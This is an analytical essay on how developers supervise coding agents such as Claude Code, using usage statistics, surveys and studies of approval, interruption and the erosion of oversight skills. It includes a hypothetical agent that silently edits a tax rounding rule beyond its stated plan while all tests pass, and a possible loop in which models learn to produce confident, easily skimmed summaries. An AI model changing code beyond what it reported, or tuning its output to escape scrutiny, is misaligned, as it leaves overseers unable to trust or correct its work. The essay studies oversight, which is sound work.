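Programmers often add a context file to a project to tell an agent how the code works and how to change it. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tested these files and, according to Lindley and colleagues, found that they raised the cost of running coding agents and did not generally make the agents more successful.

The extra cost arises because an agent has to process the file as well as the code. The reason success didn't improve is less clear. An agent may be able to find much of the same information by reading the code, or the file may contain advice that doesn't apply to the task. Some files may still help, especially those that record decisions the code doesn't reveal.

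Users can also correct an agent's model of what they want by giving feedback. But Sharma and colleagues (2026), whose study Lindley and colleagues cite, found that people gave AI models infrequent and low-quality feedback. If a user writes only "that's not right", the agent can tell that it made a mistake but has to guess which part was wrong. If the user writes nothing, the agent may have no sign of a mistake.

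### How often users approve, interrupt and correct

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files, but users can let it approve its own actions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions chose it in over 40%.

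Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

But people who approve each action can also intervene by refusing a request, which doesn't count as an interruption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. If a turn has five requests and each has an independent 7% chance of refusal, the user refuses at least one in about 30% of turns. If she switches to automatic approval and interrupts in 9% of turns instead of 5%, she intervenes much less often overall. The 30% figure may be too high, since real turns may have fewer requests and refusals may cluster,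 but a higher interruption rate doesn't by itself show closer supervision.

The comparison also doesn't separate learning from selection, because people who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the results in February averaged about five a day.

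*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides data from outside Anthropic, with nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The table compares the paper's results for Claude Code with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | All interactive users, or new sign-ups for comparisons by experience | Open-source developers who chose to share their logs |
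| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| User interrupts | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much code the agent wrote |
| Agent stops to ask | More often than users interrupt | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns |
| User objects after a turn | Not reported | About 46% of prompts |

The objections in the last row include corrections, rejections and reports that something failed. Objections and interruptions together make up about half of all prompts. Even so, a language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or higher on a 100-point scale of success. Many of the objections were probably routine, such as pasting in an error message so that the agent could fix the error.

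The two sources disagree about whether Claude Code asks questions more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often, and noted that their figure for the agent's stops was much lower than Anthropic's. The populations differ, and the researchers may have counted different things. Anthropic's reasons for stopping include gathering test results (21%) and requesting passwords or access (12%), as well as clarifying vague requests (13%), so a count limited to clarifying questions would be lower.

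Anthropic reported its own figures about an agent it sells. Claude classified many of the sessions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them to check the classifications. Anthropic also uses the results to argue against laws that would require people to approve every action. Baumann and colleagues also relied on language models to label their data, but they published it, so others can check the labels. Developers who publish their logs may be more enthusiastic or more careful than most.

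### What a silent user might be thinking

A usage log records when a user objects, but not why she stays silent. She may have checked the agent's work and found it correct, skimmed it, or misunderstood it. She may also have noticed a mistake and fixed it herself without telling the agent.

Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and its user corrects 16 of them. Six months later, she corrects only 8 in 100 turns. The agent may now make only 10 mistakes, and she still corrects 80% of them. Or it may still make 20, and she now corrects only 40%. The number of corrections alone can't distinguish these two cases.

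Anthropic's employees stepped in an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better performance could explain the drop, but Claude judged the success rate, and nobody measured how carefully the employees checked its work.

*SWE-Together* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. It turned real coding sessions into repeatable tasks in which a language model played the user. Agents that performed better received fewer corrections from this simulated user, so fewer corrections don't necessarily mean less attention. But a person's attention can fall over an afternoon, and the experiment doesn't show how attentive real users were.

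In the SWE-chat data, developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote at least 99% of the final code, compared with 56% in sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote some of it. Baumann and colleagues note that developers may have kept more when the agent wrote nearly everything because its code fitted the task better, or because they checked it less.

They also ran an automated security scanner on the code before and after each change. It found about 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, 0.15 when both wrote code and 0.12 when the developer wrote it all. Developers objected to the agent's work at similar rates in all three cases. They may have objected to mistakes that were easy to see, such as a broken button, and missed security flaws that had no immediate effect. The comparison wasn't controlled, and people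 may give agents different kinds of projects from those they write themselves. Scanners can also flag harmless code.

A user may also be silent because she has chosen to leave something to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A shop owner who asks for a stock-tracking program can leave the agent to decide how it sorts a list, but she needs to understand choices that affect her business, such as whether returned goods count as stock. The log may record such a choice as a technical decision by the agent.

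Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied users' understanding more directly in Claude conversations from April and May 2026. According to a summary published by Anthropic, people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced, but they varied in how much of it they understood. The lab chose its own questions, but Claude answered them about each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. They did not test what users could explain afterwards.

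### What users say they believe

Surveys and interviews can reveal beliefs that don't appear in usage logs. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of about 600 regular users of three partial automation systems, all of which require constant supervision. Among people who used Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

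A driver may feel at ease eating lunch at the wheel and still know that her car can miss a stopped truck, so comfort doesn't necessarily mean she misunderstands what the car can do. The differences between brands could come from the systems' designs, since Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and ProPILOT Assist doesn't. They could also come from advertising, or from the kinds of people who buy each car. The institute's 2025 survey of Subaru owners, described earlier, covered alerts rather than these attitudes, so it doesn't show whether they have changed.

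People who work with several AI agents at once have more to keep track of. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 developers who were early users of multi-agent tools. The developers thought of the agents as a team of specialists, such as an assistant and a reviewer. They worried that errors would pass from one agent to the next and that agents would get stuck in unproductive loops. They wanted to see the messages between agents so that they could trace a mistake to its source.

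Thinking of the agents as a team can help users remember which one does what, but it can also mislead them. A human reviewer often knows different things from the author, but an agent checking another agent that runs on the same language model may make the same mistake. All 13 developers in the study worked at Microsoft, and an attempt to recruit from outside communities got one response from 18 people. People who know less about how these tools work may imagine them quite differently.

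*Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, examines how software developers supervise agents. According to Lindley and colleagues, it describes four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that some experienced developers also took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

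Both shortcuts save time and often work. But suppose an agent's plan is to change how a shop calculates discounts, and the agent also edits a rounding rule that the tax calculation uses. If no test covers tax, a developer who has read the plan and seen every test pass has no reason to suspect a problem. Her model of the agent is wrong because she expects it to change only what it said it would.

### Do agents make people worse at overseeing them?

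Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use. Supervising an agent requires knowing the subject, following what the agent is doing and thinking critically about its work, and people practise these skills less as the agent does more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because automation leaves people least prepared for the unusual cases in which they are most needed.

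Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents adds to the problem. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging a stream of requests and reasoning that arrives faster than she can read it. After enough routine requests, she may approve them without much thought. Developers may then treat her approvals as evidence of good work and train the next version to produce more confident, easily skimmed summaries, which she would check even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

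Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives its user results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, since a tired user may not read them closely and a persuasive explanation can make the user less critical.

Some of the usage data fit their argument. People accept nearly all permission requests, experienced users turn on automatic approval more often, and in the SWE-chat data, agents rarely ask for clarification. The share of SWE-chat sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The machine learning team in Lindley and colleagues' study described a growing gap between what agents produced and what people understood.

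None of this shows that anyone's skills have declined. A 93% acceptance rate may be appropriate if 93% of the requests are harmless. Developers in the SWE-chat data objected just as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code, which suggests that they hadn't become entirely passive. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which fits poorly with the idea that people simply stop paying attention, although these interruptions may partly replace the refusals they used to make.

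Anthropic's June report suggests that a loss of expertise would matter. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task and looked for firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5–7%. But Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected it, so the rating may reflect how the session went as well as what the user already knew. The report also doesn't follow individuals to see whether their expertise rises or falls with use.

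Mitchell and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the user catches. An employer could do this when people start using an agent and again six months later, with errors of similar difficulty. If a user caught 16 of 20 the first time and 8 of 20 the second, her supervision would have become less effective, however many corrections appeared in the ordinary logs. To tell whether using the agent had caused the decline, the employer would need a comparison group who did the same work without it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge people's performance.
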